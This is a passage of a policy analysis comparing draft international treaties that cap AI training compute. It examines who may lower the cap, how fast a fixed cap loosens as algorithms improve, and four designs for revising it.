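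The EU's threshold is also less demanding for governments than a cap would be, because a developer that crosses it may still train the model. That may be partly why member states let the Commission change the figure. They might have kept a direct vote if the figure had limited which models European companies could build.

Adoption by silence also exists outside the EU. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, technical amendments can take effect unless they are opposed by more than a third of the parties, or by parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. But a government that objects is generally not bound by the amendment. If a compute treaty copied that exemption, the United States or China could object to a lower cap and keep training under the old one.

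## Applying the IPCC procedure to a falling global compute cap

Several groups have drafted agreements that would forbid training AI models above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Most of the drafts say who may change the cap, but they don't require it to fall on a schedule. If nobody lowers it, the same cap allows more capable models as training methods improve.

### Who could change the cap

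The earliest detailed text is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Andrea Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. It would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Member countries would review the cap in Geneva at least once a year, and according to the text, dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Members would also negotiate the creation of an agency to adjust both thresholds. But the treaty has no voting rule for changing the cap, so it is unclear whether a single government could block a change.

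Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. A model treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. Member governments would have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in their jurisdictions to a new international agency before the run started.

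The agency's staff would propose changes to these figures, and its Director-General could change them at once if waiting posed a security risk. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless it was approved by a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would first seek consensus. If it hadn't reached one after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the cap, even if the United States and China both opposed it.

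In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the caps and the 30-day emergency power but replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any council decision, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that monitors training. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who holds power and that fewer members can act faster.

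The revised agreement is less clear about what happens if the council does nothing. In one clause, the technical body only "proposes" changes, and the council drops any change on which it lacks consensus. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, the technical body can update thresholds itself, subject to a veto. Under the first reading, the old cap stays if the council does nothing, so a government could delay a lower cap by staying silent. Under the second, the lower cap would stand, and the government would have to veto it openly.

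Scholefield and colleagues propose a threshold for oversight rather than a cap. Models above it would need audits, and governments would have to pause the development of any that posed unacceptable risk. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, but the proposal does not specify its level, the voting rule or how often the institutes would revise it. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, although other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The treaty would need to specify which of them represented China.

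Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses the opposite problem of when to relax a cap. Finke imagines a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke accepts that better methods would keep making models more capable under a fixed cap, but provides only for raising the cap.

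| Draft | Cap | Who may change it | Vote | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | The parties, later an agency | Not specified | Review at least once a year |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | Director-General for 30 days, then a council of 15 | Consensus, or a majority after 24 hours | As needed |
| Scher and colleagues | The same | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | Both must agree | As needed |
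| Scholefield and colleagues | None, only a threshold for oversight | AI safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Finke | Not specified | The parties, on conditions a new body proposes | Agreement of the parties | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |

The book's treaty and MIRI's revision would also let staff test the models that developers trained below the cap and use the results to decide whether the cap should change. IPCC authors have no such power. The test results would mostly stay secret, though, so governments would again have to trust a number whose basis they could not fully inspect.

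### How far a fixed cap drifts

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a cap of C should fall to C ÷ g^L after L years. If it stays at C, it allows g^L times the intended effective compute (actual FLOP multiplied by the improvement in methods).

The cap also ages between revisions, which adds to the review lag. Suppose reviewers stop taking evidence six months before a new cap takes effect, and the cap stays in force for two years. On its last day, it rests on evidence 2.5 years old. The table shows how far a cap of 10^24 FLOP should have fallen after 2.5 years and after other intervals, using two values of g within the range of published estimates.

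| Age of the evidence | Too loose by, if g = 3 | Correct cap, if g = 3 | Too loose by, if g = 6 | Correct cap, if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 1 year | 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2.5 years | 16 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 88 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 5 years, a short IPCC cycle | 243 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 7 years, close to the length of the sixth cycle | 2,187 | 4.6 × 10^20 | about 280,000 | 3.6 × 10^18 |

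Holding reviews more often can help more than finishing each one faster. In the example with a six-month lag and a two-year interval, the cap ends up 16 times too loose if g = 3. Cutting the lag to three months reduces that to 12, but holding reviews every year reduces it to about 5.

The first reduction in the cap may already be overdue when a treaty begins. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better methods. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain they cite, a developer could train an equally capable model within the cap about a year later.

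A cap that falls correctly will eventually become hard to enforce, because clusters too small to be monitored will be able to reach it quickly. Under the same draft, inspectors would not monitor clusters with computing power equal to 16 or fewer H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they need around a week for 10^22 FLOP, so reaching 10^24 would take nearly two years. After 2.5 years with g = 3, the correct cap would be 6.4 × 10^22, which the same chips could reach in less than seven weeks. With g = 6, they would need about eight days to reach the cap.

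The parties would therefore have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips as well as the cap, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked perfectly, the cap would not need to fall. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a cap based on evidence 2.5 years old would be 2.8 times too loose instead of 16 times. But a research ban is much more intrusive than a cap, and an IPCC-style review would not make it easier to enforce.

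### Why g may not stay constant

The rows for five and seven years show the size of the problem but are not forecasts, since g is unlikely to hold steady for that long. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is one reason to doubt that g will stay constant. If algorithmic progress itself doubled in speed, a g of 3 would become 9. A cap left unchanged for one year at the old rate and then 18 months at the new one would be 81 times too loose.

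Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the transformer design cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An innovation of that size on the day after a review would leave the new cap 7.2 times too loose, however quickly the reviewers had worked. An emergency power like the Director-General's could help if the agency learned of the innovation in time.

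A treaty could itself change g. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how quickly AI software improves:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute for research quadrupled while labour stayed the same, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast and a g of 3 would become roughly 8. This is a problem for a cap on individual training runs, because developers that can't use their chips for one huge run may use them for thousands of small experiments. The cap could then speed up the progress that makes it obsolete. This is uncertain, since some improvements may only show up at large scale.

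One alternative is to limit research compute directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. By Tadepalli's formula, that would reduce a g of 3 to about 1.9 if total compute and labour stayed the same. This calculation combines two separate proposals and depends on an exponent that nobody knows precisely. Inspectors would also have to decide which work counted as capabilities research, a harder job than counting the FLOP in a single run.

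### Who gains from delay

A fixed compute cap gets weaker every month as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a government can loosen the cap just by blocking its revision. Most numerical limits in arms control don't loosen this way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton measures the same explosive energy every year, so blocking a revision would have left that limit as strict as before.

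Countries with strong AI developers gain most when a reduction in the cap is delayed, because their companies can use the extra effective compute. Countries without such companies take on more risk and may get little in return. Even a country with strong developers has a reason to hesitate before blocking a reduction, since its rivals would get the looser cap too. It would be most tempted to block one if it thought its own companies could use the delay better than its rivals could.

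The government doesn't have to admit to any of this. It can ask for a longer review, question the definition of a capability or say that the data are incomplete. As in the IPCC's timetable dispute, other governments could not easily tell whether it was sincere.

Delay also gives an objecting government bargaining power. Suppose a review finds that efficiency improved sixfold over the past year, so the cap should fall by a factor of 6, but one government refuses to accept more than a factor of 3. If the others agree to that, the cap will be twice as high as it should be. If they hold out, it will stay six times too high, and further efficiency gains will loosen it while they argue. Holding out makes sense only if they expect to win soon, and the objecting government knows this. It could also demand a concession on trade or access to chips in return for accepting the full cut.

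Companies would have reasons to influence the timing too. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date would give interested groups a date to organise their lobbying around, and that developers confident that a limit will end could prepare to expand quickly. A known date for lowering the cap would also create a rush to train before the cut. If a run may finish under the cap in force when it started, a developer that starts just before a threefold cut can use three times as much compute as one that starts the next day.

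### Four ways to decide

Even if a standing group of experts estimates g every year and the treaty states which capabilities to forbid and how much risk to tolerate, the parties still have to decide how an estimate becomes a new cap. The table compares four designs. Its times are rough estimates that assume no unusual disputes.

| Design | Speed | Credibility with experts | Acceptance by governments |
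|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPCC approval | About six months from evidence to new cap at best, with no limit if one government holds out | High for the chapters, lower for a summary that omits part of the range | High for any number that gets through |
| Governments approve the method once and experts update the number | About three months | High while the method suits current models | Depends on one difficult negotiation |
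| The experts' number stands unless a set majority objects | Three to six months, depending on whether it applies while governments consider it | High, because governments can reject it but not reword it | Low among outvoted governments |
| The cap falls by a preset factor during the review | No wait | Low for the preset factor, higher after each correction | Predictable, but hard to accept if the factor proves too steep |

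Full IPCC approval, which requires consensus among governments, would give the cap the widest political support, but any single government could block a reduction in the cap and benefit from doing so. Defenders could reply that a treaty can't force a great power to comply with a cap it rejects, so the consensus rule only makes explicit a veto that such countries already have.

That reply justifies a veto for the United States and China, as in MIRI's revised draft, but not for all 195 members of the IPCC, most of which could not undermine a cap by leaving the treaty. Approval also produces less support than it appears to, since the United States approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming and then declined to endorse its findings. Full approval seems better suited to the definitions and the tolerated risk, which need revising less often than the number.

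**Approving the method once** would avoid a yearly fight over the result. Governments would agree on the tests, the data and the formula, and the experts would then apply them. But governments might fight just as hard over the method, because they could try each version on existing data and see which gave the loosest cap. In the published studies, one method gives a g of 2.1 and another gives 6. After three years, a cap based on the first would be 23 times as high as one based on the second. A good method can also become outdated. For example, a formula based on pretraining loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning that Kaplan mentions.

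The parties could limit both problems by approving two methods and giving each an expiry date. The experts would publish both results every year, and a large gap between them would trigger an early review. Otherwise the parties could renew the methods every three years, the interval between review conferences in both the book's treaty and MIRI's revision. Governments would still try to predict which method favoured them, but this would be harder for models that did not exist yet. Finke raises another difficulty, that governments may refuse to be bound by a council that weighs the risks differently from them. This objection is weaker if the experts' only job under the treaty is to measure efficiency.

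**Letting the experts' number stand unless a set majority objects** means that opponents have to gather the votes, as in the EU. The treaty could, for example, require ten votes on a council of 15 to reject a new cap. The number could apply provisionally while governments considered it, much as the Director-General's emergency changes would in the two drafts, so that nobody would gain by prolonging the discussion.

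This design could break down if the outvoted government were the American or Chinese one. That government's companies would bear much of the cost, and it might leave the treaty. The drafts include terms to discourage this. Under the book's treaty, a country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. That could deter a medium-sized country, but a great power willing to break with the treaty might also keep its chips. The parties could give the United States and China a veto over each new cap to keep them in, but either could then delay reductions again unless something else lowered the cap in the meantime.

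**A preset interim reduction** would keep the cap falling while the experts worked and governments argued. The treaty would lower the cap by a fixed factor, preferably every month rather than once a year. Dividing the cap by 3 over a year means cutting it by about 9% a month, so a developer that started a run just before a cut could use less than 10% more compute than if it had started just after.

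The weakness here is that negotiators would have to choose the factor years in advance, while g can change at any time. But a fixed cap is equivalent to assuming that g is 1, which is almost certainly less accurate. If the treaty assumes 3 and the true value is 6, the cap will be 5.7 times too loose after 2.5 years, while a fixed cap would be 88 times too loose. If the true value is 2, the cap will be 2.8 times too strict, while a fixed cap would be 5.7 times too loose.

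Governments content with an overly strict cap could still block a correction. To prevent this, the treaty could limit the preset reduction to 18 months at a time, after which the experts' latest number would replace it automatically unless a set majority objected. Over 18 months, a preset factor of 3 a year would make the cap about 1.8 times too strict if g were 2, or 2.8 times too loose if g were 6. The treaty would also need a floor at the lowest level inspectors could enforce. If that level were 10^22 FLOP, a cap that started at 10^24 and fell threefold a year would reach it in a little over four years.
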